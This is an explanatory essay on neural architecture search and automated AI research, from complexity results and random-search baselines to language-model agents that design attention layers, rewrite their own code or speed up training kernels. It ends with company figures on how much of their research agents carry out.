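De Wynter (2019), in *On the Bounds of Function Approximations*, describes architecture search as finding the chain of at most $n$ building blocks whose outputs on some test inputs are closest to those of an unknown target function. The blocks, $n$, the target function and the test inputs are given.

De Wynter proves that no program can reach zero error for every continuous function over its whole domain. If chains are built from a finite set of blocks and have limited length, there are finitely many of them, and most functions match none. If the set of blocks is infinite, some chain may match the target function exactly, but recognising it requires deciding whether two programs always behave identically, which is undecidable. Some functions also cannot be computed at all.

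The theorem therefore concerns perfect accuracy on every function. A developer who wants a network to make fewer mistakes on photographs doesn't need perfect accuracy or a method that works for every function, and de Wynter notes that neural networks can approximate a large class of functions to within any error above zero.

De Wynter also calls exhaustive search intractable, because the number of chains grows exponentially with their length. But this applies to only one method, and he describes another that needs less computation. It scores only some of the chains and uses the results to decide which to try next. This search isn't guaranteed to find the best chain, and how well it does depends entirely on how it chooses.

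*An Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Subarchitecture Extraction* (de Wynter, 2020) contains the NP-hardness result. An engineer has already decided which kinds of layer a network will use but can still choose their sizes, and wants the network to be small, fast and accurate. Is there a choice of sizes and weights that keeps the number of weights, the number of steps per answer and the error rate below three given limits? The proof that this is NP-hard is short:

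1. Allow only one choice of sizes.
2. Set the limits on weights and steps to infinity.
3. The remaining question is whether any weights bring the error below the limit. This is the training problem, which Blum and Rivest and others had already shown to be NP-hard.

Because the hard cases involve no choice of architecture, the theorem shows only that finding the best architecture and its best weights is at least as hard as training one network. It does not show that choosing the architecture adds any difficulty. If gradient descent trains networks well enough, an engineer with 1,000 candidates can train them all. De Wynter writes that the result is not necessarily limiting in practice.

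He also offers an approximate method, which sorts the candidates by size and briefly trains, say, every tenth one. Under certain assumptions, the method's choice is at most nine places in the list away from the best candidate that the training procedure could reach. However, one step in the proof is doubtful because it implies that after the same number of training steps, a shallower network always has an error at least as low as a deeper one's, which is often false.

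A third hardness claim comes from the two-level structure of the problem. Shukla, Sinha and Hamid (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, write it in roughly this form:

$$\min_a \; E_{\text{val}}\big(w^*(a), a\big) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w E_{\text{train}}(w, a).$$

The inner problem is to find the best weights $w^*(a)$ for an architecture $a$ on the training data. The outer problem is to find the architecture whose trained network has the lowest error on separate validation data. Two-level problems like this are NP-hard in general, even when all the numbers in them are small. But the general class also includes toll setting and electricity bidding, and the result again concerns exact solutions in the worst case, so the difficulty of finding a good architecture has to be measured.

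### From 800 processors to one

The modern field began with a search by Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google. A network called the controller generated an architecture piece by piece, and the software trained that architecture and used its accuracy as the reward for improving the controller. According to *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2022), the search used 800 graphics processors (GPUs) for two weeks, or about 31 years on a single GPU. The resulting networks were competitive with the best human designs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and Penn Treebank, a collection of English text.

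Nearly all that time went into training thousands of networks from scratch, so later researchers looked for ways to avoid doing this. One was to search only for a small pattern of operations, called a cell, and build the network by stacking copies of it. A cell found using small photographs usually works on larger ones too if the engineer stacks more copies.

Another way to reduce the computation was to train one large network that contains every candidate architecture as a part, so that the candidates share weights. DARTS also makes the choice of architecture continuous. Each connection starts as a weighted mixture of all the available operations, gradient descent adjusts the mixture, and only the strongest operations remain at the end. Within about two years, comparable searches needed one GPU instead of hundreds.

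### Random search as a rival

These methods became increasingly elaborate, but few researchers had checked whether the elaboration helped. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, point out that two leading papers had compared their methods with as few as one and eight random architectures. They gave random search a fairer trial:

1. Pick architectures at random and train each for one pass through the data.
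2. Keep the best quarter and train them four times as long.
3. Repeat until the survivors have had up to 300 passes.

In two days on one GPU, random search tested more than 300 architectures for Penn Treebank. The best had a perplexity of 56.4, equivalent to choosing each next word from about 56 equally likely words. The published figure for ENAS, a leading method that used a trained controller and shared weights, was 56.3. On CIFAR-10, random search had an error rate of 2.85%, against 2.89% for ENAS.

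Li and Talwalkar then combined random search with shared weights and reached a perplexity of 55.5, slightly better than the 55.7 published for DARTS. A second run with different random numbers reached only 56.5, so chance affected the result more than the choice between these methods did. None of the 12 recent papers they examined provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. A hand-designed network had the best perplexity in their comparison, 54.4, though it used an output layer that the automated searches had not tried.

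### The top 100/k percent

The success of random search is less surprising given a simple fact about ranks. Line up all the designs from best to worst and give each a position between 0 (the best) and 1 (the worst). A random pick is equally likely to land anywhere on this line. The chance that all of $k$ picks land beyond position $x$ is $(1-x)^k$, so the average position of the best pick is

$$\int_0^1 (1-x)^k\,dx = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

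The best of $k$ random picks is on average in about the top $100/k$ percent of designs, whatever the size of the design space. With 100 picks, that is about the top 1%.

However, the formula doesn't measure how good a design in the top 1% is. If only one design in a trillion works at all, nearly the whole top 1% is useless. Random search did well in Li and Talwalkar's experiments because experts had built the design space from parts that already worked. According to White and colleagues' survey, performance varies rather little among the roughly $10^{18}$ architectures in the DARTS space.

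In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020), Bender, Liu and colleagues tested what happens when experts fix fewer of the design choices. They searched three design spaces for networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, and compared the architectures found by a guided search with random ones that ran at about the same speed. The guided search took about as much computation as training 15 to 30 random architectures. The table gives accuracies in percent.

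| Size of design space | Average random design | Best of 250 random designs | Guided search | Earlier published design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about $10^{21}$ | 74.1 | 75.6 | 76.3 | 76.2 |
| about $10^{28}$ | 72.1 | 74.8 | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| about $10^{43}$ | 71.7 | 74.9 | 76.6 | 76.5 |

The best of 250 random designs is in about the top 0.4% of each space. In the largest space, that leaves roughly $4 \times 10^{40}$ better designs. Random search scored 1.7 points below guided search there, compared with 0.7 points below in the smallest space. Guided search did no worse as the space grew by 22 orders of magnitude, but it hardly improved on the designs researchers already had. These experiments are therefore better evidence that search can recover good designs than that it can surpass them.

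### Local search where every design has a score

To measure how good a search is, researchers need to know what it missed, so they have built benchmarks by training every architecture in a small design space and publishing the scores. NAS-Bench-101 contains 423,624 architectures, each trained three times. NAS-Bench-201 uses a cell with six connections and a choice of five operations for each, which gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ architectures. Anyone can then run a search by looking up scores and check whether it found the best design.

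*Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search* (White, Nolen and Savani, 2020) tested local search on these benchmarks. Local search starts from a random architecture, scores all its neighbours (the architectures that differ from it by one change), moves to the best one, and repeats until no neighbour is better. Each architecture in NAS-Bench-201 has 24 neighbours, because each of its six connections could have any of four other operations.

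They started a local search from each of the 15,625 architectures, using three kinds of score. The first was an architecture's average accuracy over the three training runs. The second was its accuracy in a single run, which is less reliable because training the same architecture twice gives slightly different accuracies. The third was a random number.

| Score | Designs with no better neighbour | Average number of steps | Searches that reached the best design |
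|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three runs | 21 | 5.4 | 47.4% |
| Single run | 55 | 5.0 | 6.7% |
| Random numbers | 616 | 2.6 | 0.7% |

When scores are assigned at random, each design has a 1 in 25 chance of beating its 24 neighbours, so a search should get stuck at about 625 designs. The actual count was 616. The no-free-lunch theorems average over random scores like these. With real scores, there were only 21 such designs. Local search found the best design in almost half of all attempts, after five or so rounds of checking 24 neighbours, or about 130 designs. Picking 130 designs at random would include the best one less than 1% of the time. Local search's success is direct evidence that small changes to these networks tend to have small effects.

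The middle row shows how much success depends on measurement. With the same designs and possible changes, using one training run instead of the average of three reduced the success rate from 47.4% to 6.7%. The test is strict, since a search that ends at the second-best design counts as a failure. Even so, White and colleagues conclude that making training more consistent is as worthwhile as inventing new search methods.

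Local search was also tested on the DARTS space, which has $10^{18}$ architectures. Nobody can train them all, so a statistical model predicts their scores. With 300 evaluations and the noise removed, local search beat random search, evolution and two more sophisticated methods. This result is weaker evidence, because the model may smooth over irregularities in the real scores.

### How rugged the landscape is

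One can picture the scores in a design space as heights in a landscape, with similar designs close together. If the landscape is smooth and has one main peak, a search only has to keep climbing. *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models* (Huang and Li, 2023) maps more than 1,500 such landscapes, based on tests of over 11 million configurations. Most were for hyperparameters, the settings an engineer chooses before training, such as the step size in gradient descent. These landscapes were fairly smooth and became flatter near the top, and most had close to a single peak.

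The landscape of NAS-Bench-101 is more rugged. Among about 359,000 of its architectures, Huang and Li counted 5,908 peaks, or one for every 61 designs. More than 90% of single changes altered the accuracy by over 0.1%. Still, on a walk from neighbour to neighbour, the correlation between one design's accuracy and the next was 0.60, where 0 would mean that one design's accuracy does not help predict the next. A search can therefore make steady progress, but it will often stop at a minor peak and have to start again.

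Huang and Li also found that an architecture's performance partway through training predicts its final performance well. In NAS-Bench-101, the ranking of architectures after about a third of the training had a correlation of 0.90 with the final ranking. In NAS-Bench-201, 10 of the 200 passes through the data were enough for a reasonable ranking. A search that stops training poor candidates early can therefore try many more with the same amount of compute.

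Designs that worked well for one set of photographs usually worked well for another, but the landscapes differed considerably when the task was to recognise hand gestures from muscle signals or to predict the flow of a fluid. Huang and Li did not map any large language models, because training one for every point in a landscape would cost far too much. We therefore don't know whether the landscapes of language models are equally smooth.

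### Starting from high-school mathematics

All these design spaces contain parts that people took decades to invent, and every candidate learns by gradient descent, so experts may have done the hard part before the search began. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *AutoML-Zero* by removing those parts. Their search had to write whole learning algorithms from 65 operations typically learned by high school, such as adding numbers and multiplying vectors. The researchers deliberately left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning.

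Each candidate is a program with three functions. Setup runs once, Predict sees an input and has to produce an answer, and Learn then sees the correct answer and may change the program's memory. For example, this program learns a linear rule:

```
Setup:    s3 = 0.01
Predict:  s1 = dot(v1, v0)
Learn:    s2 = s0 - s1
          s2 = s2 * s3
          v2 = s2 * v0
          v1 = v1 + v2
```

Here `v0` is the input, `s0` the correct answer, `s1` the prediction and `v1` the weights, which start at zero. Suppose the input is (1, 2) and the correct answer is 5. The program first predicts 0, so the error is 5. It multiplies the error by 0.01 and by each input value, then adds the results, 0.05 and 0.10, to the weights. Given the same input again, it predicts 0.25, which is slightly closer. To score a program, the software trains it this way and then tests it on new examples with Learn switched off.

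Good programs are rare in this space. Even after Real and colleagues fixed the number of instructions and removed unnecessary operations, only about one random program in $10^7$ fit a linear rule better than a standard hand-written method. For some other trivial tasks, the figure was as low as one in $10^{12}$.

Their main method was evolution. It starts with a population of empty programs and repeats three steps:

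1. Remove the oldest program.
2. Pick ten others at random and copy the best of them.
3. Usually, change the copy in one of three ways: insert or delete an instruction, replace all the instructions in one function with random ones, or change one detail of an instruction, such as where it stores its result.

Many changes make no difference to what a program does, so the software also looks for duplicates. It runs each new program for ten training steps and ten test steps on fixed examples, and turns the predictions into a short fingerprint. If an earlier program had the same fingerprint, the new one gets that program's score without a full test. This made the search four times faster. If two different programs happen to share a fingerprint, the search loses a candidate and continues.

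To compare evolution with random search, Real and colleagues gave both the same total number of evaluations and counted the successes. They counted at most one success per run of evolution, which put it at a disadvantage, since one run may produce several copies of a good program. Evolution was still five times more efficient at finding a method for linear rules, and its advantage grew as good programs became rarer. When the rule was nonlinear, random search found nothing.

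Evolutionary search has an advantage over random guessing when partly correct programs score higher. Suppose a program needs six particular instructions, and a random guess has a 1 in 100 chance of getting each one right. Guessing all six together takes about $10^{12}$ attempts. If each correct instruction improves the score by itself, a search can find them one at a time in about 600 attempts. If only the complete set improves the score, as with a password, evolution does no better than guessing.

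### The rediscovery of backpropagation

For the non-linear tasks, Real and colleagues generated the correct answers with small two-layer networks whose weights were random. When the search used a single task, evolution found a program with that network's weights written into it, which scored well without learning anything. With 100 tasks, each generated with different weights, fixed weights no longer worked, and evolution produced a two-layer network together with backpropagation. Backpropagation works out how each weight contributes to the error, and people use it to train nearly all neural networks.

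Real and colleagues still helped the search in this experiment by allowing only operations that such networks use and by fixing the number of instructions. In the next experiment they lifted both restrictions, and the task was to tell apart two classes of CIFAR-10 images, such as two kinds of animal. Evolution started from empty programs, and in 13 of 20 runs it found an algorithm that beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of classes not used in the search. The best algorithm later reached 84.1% accuracy on full-size images, compared with 82.2% for the hand-designed network and 77.7% for a linear method. It normalised its gradients and combined the weights from all stages of training, two techniques that people had also invented.

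The algorithms that the search found also depended on the task. When programs could make only a few passes through the data, all 30 runs produced learning steps that shrink over time, a standard technique. With ten times as many passes, only three of 30 runs did.

These results were modest and took a lot of computation. The experiment on pairs of classes used 10,000 processes, which would cover roughly $10^{13}$ programs in five days at the speeds Real and colleagues report. The winning program was still much weaker than the image networks of the time. The programs had no loops, so evolution would have had to discover each layer of a deeper network separately. People also had to work out which numbers in the winning program were settings that needed adjusting for a new task.

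The experiment still weakens the claim that good learning algorithms are too rare for a machine to find. They were about as rare as critics might expect, but evolution found them because partial solutions scored higher than no solution. A self-improving AI would also have a large advantage over AutoML-Zero, since it could start with everything people have already invented.

### Learning rules found by machine

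Later searches did start from human inventions. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Xiangning Chen and colleagues, mostly at Google, searched for a better optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. They began with AdamW, a standard optimiser that people had designed, and let evolution modify its code. Good rules were rare here too, and the best of two million random programs was clearly worse than AdamW. After the researchers had simplified the best evolved program by hand, the result was Lion:

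$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\big[\operatorname{sign}(0.9\,m + 0.1\,g) + \lambda w\big], \qquad m \leftarrow 0.99\,m + 0.01\,g.$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $g$ its current gradient, $m$ a running average of past gradients and $\eta$ the step size. The term $\lambda w$ pulls the weight slightly towards 0. If $m$ is 0.5 and $g$ is −2, the combination is $0.45 - 0.2 = 0.25$. Lion uses only the sign of this result, which is positive, so it reduces the weight by $\eta$, apart from the pull towards 0. Every weight therefore moves by about the same amount, however large its gradient. Lion stores one number per weight, whereas AdamW stores two.

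Chen and colleagues reported that Lion raised the accuracy of some image networks on ImageNet by up to two percentage points, and that Google used it in its search advertising system. On some other tasks, the improvement was small or not statistically significant.

*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, which Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in Nature in 2025, describes a machine search for a reinforcement learning rule. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding successful actions, and the rule determines how rewards change the agent. Researchers normally write this rule themselves, but Oh and colleagues used a neural network. They trained many agents with it in many environments, and used gradient descent to adjust it so that the agents earned more reward. The resulting rule beat every existing one on a standard set of Atari video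 games. It also did better than several leading methods on tests that weren't used to discover it.

Oh and colleagues wrote the learning rule as a network instead of a program, which made the search better suited to gradient descent. A tiny change to one of a network's weights nearly always has a tiny effect, whereas changing one instruction in a program can ruin it. However, people find such a rule harder to understand than a one-line formula like Lion's, a drawback that Real and colleagues had noted in earlier learned optimisers.

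How easy a design space is to search therefore depends on its building blocks and on how designs are written down, both of which a designer can influence. Better blocks make good designs more common, and a suitable notation makes the effects of small changes more gradual. A search confined to ready-made blocks is less likely to find anything truly new. But a discovery can become a building block for the next search, so a machine is not limited to raw arithmetic or the blocks people supplied at the start.

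### Architecture search since 2025

Random search, DARTS and AutoML-Zero date from an earlier period, when researchers typically searched for better image classifiers. Shukla and colleagues report that methods that use gradients to adjust the architecture and weights together now generally find better networks, with less computation, than methods that sample architectures one by one. They write that automated designs match or beat hand-made ones, which was already true of some image tasks before 2020.

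For large language models, developers use architecture search mainly to make existing networks cheaper to run. In 2025, Nvidia built its largest Llama-Nemotron model from Meta's Llama model with 405 billion weights. For each layer, Nvidia's software chose between the original and substitutes that need less computation, such as a layer without attention. The resulting model had 253 billion weights, and Nvidia trained it further to recover lost quality. Nvidia's task is close to finding a small, fast and accurate version of a network, a problem that de Wynter proved NP-hard in 2020.

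Automated search has not replaced human invention at the level of basic designs. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, designed the transformer in 2017, and the language models of the following years were built on it. Lion, an optimiser found by automated search, did not displace AdamW as the usual choice. Moonshot trained its 2025 model Kimi K2 with a version of Muon, an optimiser designed by people.

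One explanation is that machines search well only among variations on human ideas. The compute needed to score each design probably matters at least as much. Local search in NAS-Bench-201 needed about 130 scores, which takes little compute for small image networks. At $10^{26}$ operations per training run, no developer can train 130 full-size language models to choose among them. Developers have to compare designs at a much smaller scale, where the ranking may differ, or start from better guesses. To get better guesses, recent searches often use a language model to propose the changes.

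## Language-model agents that search for better AI designs

AutoML-Zero changed its programs at random, and most of the changes were useless. A language model can make better guesses because its training data includes research papers and code. An agent, meaning a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools, can also write the code for a change, test it and use the result to choose the next one.

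Better guesses matter because testing is usually the main cost. If a fraction $p$ of proposals are improvements, finding one costs on average

$$\frac{\text{cost of a proposal} + \text{cost of a test}}{p}.$$

Suppose a test costs 10 dollars. Random changes are almost free to propose, but if only one in 10,000 helps, each improvement costs about 100,000 dollars. If an agent spends 5 dollars on each proposal and one in 10 helps, each improvement costs 150 dollars, including testing. The agent lowers the cost by proposing better designs to test, even though good designs remain just as rare in the design space.

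### The research loop

Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, used a loop with six steps:

1. **Propose.** An agent reads earlier results and describes a change, why it should help and what result would count against it.
2. **Review.** One agent checks the mathematics, and another judges whether the idea is new and worth testing. The proposer then revises the idea or withdraws it.
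3. **Implement.** A separate agent writes the code and fixes errors. Each training step may take at most 1.2 times as long as the baseline's.
4. **Train.** The software trains the new network from scratch, with the same amount of computation as the baseline.
5. **Measure.** It tests the network on several tasks.
6. **Reflect.** The proposer records what it learned, even if the idea failed, and shares the lessons with the other agents.

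Liu and colleagues searched for linear attention architectures, as did an earlier system called ASI-Arch. In ordinary attention, a language model compares each token (a word or part of a word) with all earlier ones, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. A linear attention model instead updates a memory of fixed size after each token, so doubling the text only doubles the computation. The memory can't hold everything, and the designer has to decide what it keeps and how the model corrects it.

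### ASI-Arch's 1,773 experiments

ASI-Arch first appeared in July 2025, in a paper titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. The revised version is by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. The agents started from DeltaNet, a linear attention architecture designed by people, and could look up ideas from about 100 papers. They tested their designs in three stages:

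| Weights per network | Training text | Designs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1 billion tokens | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet |
| 340 million | 1 billion tokens | about 150 | 105 "state of the art" |
| 1.3 billion | 15 billion tokens | 5 | best design 0.97 points above DeltaNet |

The search therefore produced one "state-of-the-art" design for every 17 experiments. The true success rate could be higher, since most of the 1,350 promising designs never reached the second stage. The number of discoveries grew steadily with the number of experiments. The project took about 20,000 GPU hours, or a little over two years on a single GPU.

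However, "state of the art" is a weaker claim here than it sounds. The 105 designs scored between 0.27 and 2.48 percentage points above Gated DeltaNet, the better of two human-designed baselines at that size. A new design didn't have to beat the ones the agents had already found, so all 105 passed the same threshold and don't represent successive improvements. The networks were also trained on only about three tokens per weight, far fewer than developers normally use.

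At 1.3 billion weights, the best design averaged 52.01% over 14 tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, both designed by humans. One of the five finalists scored below Mamba2. It is hard to know how much such margins mean, because Gated DeltaNet, which had beaten DeltaNet at both smaller sizes, scored 0.58 points below it at this size.

The comparison also held the amount of training text equal across designs, but not the amount of computation. The five finalists trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. In the time the slowest finalist needed, DeltaNet could have trained on 48% more text, which might have closed the gap.

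Results from small networks did not reliably predict results from larger ones. Of the 105 designs, the one with the best test score at 20 million weights ranked in the lower half at 340 million. The best design at 340 million had scored only 0.43 points above Gated DeltaNet at the smaller size. The first, low-compute stage with small networks could still help by removing weak designs, but it could not identify the best one.

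Xu and colleagues asked a language model to classify where the ideas came from. It attributed 52% to published papers, 38% to the system's own experiments and 10% to original invention. Among the 105 successful designs, only 7% of the ideas were original, while the share from experiments rose to 45%. Many of these designs combined two components that were already standard, convolutions and gates (learned controls on how much information passes through).

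The agents did learn something that applied beyond DeltaNet. They turned their results into general rules and used those rules to modify three other architectures. The best variants improved on the originals by 0.14, 0.35 and 2.05 points.

How the search was organised also made a large difference. Xu and colleagues gave ASI-Arch and OpenEvolve, a general-purpose program for evolving code, the same language model and 120 attempts each. ASI-Arch produced a valid, working design in 37% of its attempts and OpenEvolve in 8%. ASI-Arch's best design reduced the training error by 6.4%, compared with 0.9% for OpenEvolve's.

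### A team of 16 agents

Liu and colleagues worried that copies of one language model would produce similar ideas, so they gave each of their 16 agents, all running on GPT-6 Astra, an introduction to a different field, such as Bayesian filtering or the design of computer caches. Each introduction was about 2,000 words long. The agents tried to improve Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a human design from 2026, in networks with about 150 million weights.

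The team had 80 attempts, and a formula decided which agent would make the next one. Each agent's priority was

$$\text{average reward} + 0.25\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N_i}},$$

where $N_i$ is the number of attempts by that agent and $N$ the number by the whole team, with older attempts counting for less. An agent earned a reward when its design beat the best one so far. Ignoring the discount for age, suppose the team has made 40 attempts. An agent with eight attempts and an average reward of 0.10 has a priority of 0.27. One with two attempts and no reward has a priority of 0.34, so it goes next.

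Of the 80 attempts, 63 produced a network that the team could evaluate. The other 17, or 21%, ended in rejection, withdrawal or a failed implementation. The records allow a comparison between 41 designs and the earlier candidates they built on, and nine of the 41, roughly one in five, scored higher by the search's own measure.

The best design, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), came from the 68th attempt. For each token, GDN2 calculates a key and a value. It uses a matrix as its memory to predict the value from the key, then updates the matrix to reduce the error. CFDN adds a vector that contributes the same amount for every key. Suppose the correct value is 10, the vector contributes 2 and the matrix 4, which leaves an error of 4. CFDN corrects the vector first. If that removes half the error, the matrix only has to correct the remaining 2.

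Four agents contributed to this design. One added the vector, another changed what it represents, and a third, with a background in adaptive filtering, rescaled the corrections. The next version corrected the matrix before the vector, which improved text prediction but made other results worse. The fourth agent inferred from this that the vector should be corrected first. Random mutation might have made the same swap, but only by chance.

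The team then trained larger versions. Lower perplexity is better, and the other rows give accuracy in percent.

| Test | GDN2, 150 million | CFDN, 150 million | GDN2, 1.3 billion | CFDN, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| LAMBADA perplexity | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense questions | 43.60 | 43.29 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
| Finding planted facts in a text | 25.79 | 29.76 | 66.86 | 67.29 |
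| Finding facts in real documents | not tested | not tested | 32.52 | 33.41 |

This comparison is fairer than ASI-Arch's because both designs used almost exactly the same amount of computation. CFDN beat GDN2 on all five measures at the larger size, so the discovery was not limited to the small networks used in the search. The margins are small, though, and Liu and colleagues used one random seed throughout. One set of yes-or-no questions accounts for 0.81 of the 1.88 points gained in common-sense accuracy.

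To save time, the search also relied on a proxy that sometimes failed badly. Its quick test for planted facts gave each network the first token of the answer, then supplied the correct earlier tokens as the network predicted each of the rest. In the full test, the network had to write the whole answer itself. On one task with 4,000-token texts, CFDN scored 98% on the quick test and 1% on the full one, while GDN2 scored 25% and 19%.

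### What kept the search going

Liu and colleagues repeated the search with parts of the system removed. The table's search score is the average improvement over GDN2 on three measures, each scaled by how much it normally varies, so GDN2 scores 0.

| Version | Best search score | Designs tested | Designs that beat their parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.04 | 63 | 9 of 41 |
| No scientific backgrounds | 0.54 | 67 | 12 of 42 |
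| No private memory between attempts | 0.56 | 65 | 5 of 32 |
| Agents take equal turns | 0.76 | 68 | 15 of 46 |

Without the scientific backgrounds, the search reached its best score at attempt 22 and made no progress in the remaining 58. The full system kept improving with the same language model and budget, although the other version's stall is what critics who expect easy gains to run out would predict. The full system's modifications succeeded less often than those of the version without backgrounds, so its advantage came from larger gains. Liu and colleagues ran each version only once, so some of the difference may be luck.

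Changing the score also changed which designs the agents found. When the score measured only text prediction, they found a design that had a better LAMBADA perplexity than CFDN at the same size (46.40 versus 52.33) but did worse on the other tests.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, searches for a better agent instead of a better network. The language model stays fixed, and the agent modifies the code around it, such as the tools for editing files and the procedure for checking an answer. Each round has four steps:

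1. The software picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent reads records of tasks it failed and proposes a change to its own code.
3. It makes the change, which creates a new agent.
4. The software tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The archive helped because it kept agents that were not the best so far. Some of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, and a search that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

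This is fairly direct self-improvement, because an agent that writes better code can also make better changes to itself. Progress was slower when Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the modifications. But the machine could not change the language model's weights, and newer models soon passed 50% on SWE-bench with simple hand-written code around them.

A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, changes how the search chooses parents. Wenyi Wang and colleagues found that an agent's own benchmark score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so the highest-scoring agent may not be the best starting point for a search over many generations. Their software instead rates each agent by the results of all its descendants.

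### Faster training code

Other systems improve the code that trains AI models. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini language models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to score them, then builds on the best versions. Gemini's training uses kernels, which are small programs that run directly on the chip. AlphaEvolve made an important one 23% faster, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. It also sped up a kernel for attention by up to 32.5%.

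AlphaEvolve thus helped to train later versions of the model it runs on, which is the kind of loop Good described. But one such gain is far too small for an intelligence explosion. If training time fell by 1% a year, halving it would take 69 years. Kernels are also unusually easy to search, because a program can measure their speed and check their outputs against the old version's.

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, applies the same idea to a whole training program for a small language model. An agent edits the program, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better. Karpathy reported that in two days the agent tried about 700 changes to code he had already tuned by hand, and found about 20 that helped. Together, these cut the time to train a larger model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, from 2.02 to 1.80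 hours.

So about one change in 35 was worth keeping, and the gains carried over to a larger network. Liu and colleagues point out that a score based only on text prediction, like the one in autoresearch, may fail to measure abilities such as retrieving facts.

### What AI companies report about their own research

These systems worked on narrow problems that people had set up. AI companies have also begun to measure how much agents contribute to their ordinary research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked.

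A November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), examined where agents succeed and fail. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. The rate was 79% for checking on training runs but 25% for writing the complex code that runs finished models. Agents are thus weak at some tasks that seem as well defined as an architecture search.

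OpenAI's September report found that a researcher had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities and decided which ideas to pursue.

Anthropic published its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company estimates that its model Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The figure for February was below 1%, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). In August, Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did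 none of it fully autonomously.

To get these figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI systems carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. The figures therefore depend on Claude's judgement of its own contribution. The rise since February is large enough that automation probably did increase, even if the exact percentage is wrong.

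If AI agents led a quarter of the work, and that quarter took researchers no time while the rest took as long as before, research would be only about a third faster. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers its research significantly faster because of AI, though not yet twice as fast. OpenAI similarly expects progress to grow more slowly than its measures of agent use, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck. Each of its researchers now runs more experiments, but the company also has much more computing power than in 2025.

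Choosing what to try next may be one of these bottlenecks. Anthropic tested Claude on difficult decisions from real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This measure is limited because the researcher may have chosen badly.

### Variants and large departures

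The architecture searches found improvements within tens to thousands of tests, even though there were far too many possible programs to enumerate. This is strong evidence against the claim that a search must be exhaustive or blind. The agents only needed to make good proposals fairly often and to have a score that was accurate often enough.

It is less clear whether such a search can continue for long, because most of what the agents found was close to what people already had. ASI-Arch mainly combined known components, CFDN adds one mechanism to GDN2, and the Darwin Gödel Machine improved an agent's tools. None of these is comparable to the invention of the transformer.

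This is partly because the researchers did not allow larger departures. ASI-Arch's instructions called for bold changes but fixed the layer's inputs and outputs, the network's main dimensions and how computation may grow with text length. Liu and colleagues fixed the network's depth and width and trained every design with the same optimiser settings. A radically different design would probably have scored badly at first, because it might need other settings or several rounds of development to beat a mature baseline.

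Small improvements can also add up to a large one. People developed GDN2 through a series of modifications to earlier linear attention designs, and agents may not need a single large leap if they can keep adding to such a series. AlphaEvolve has already improved on human work in one well-studied area. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969.

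Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement works best when results are easy to verify, as that one was. Nearly all the work they reviewed tries to improve a system against a fixed outside standard. They distinguish this from open-ended improvement, in which the system also changes its standard. They also argue that better checks alone would not replace people in setting the direction of research, because somebody must first decide what is worth checking.

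Some systems also improve their results from one project to the next without accumulating knowledge of how to do research, a problem called "scientific amnesia" in work cited by Chen and colleagues. The private memories in Liu and colleagues' system partly remedy this within one project. A stronger test would let agents choose the problem, change any part of the design, and spend months on an idea that starts out worse than the baseline.

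## The record of step-by-step engineering

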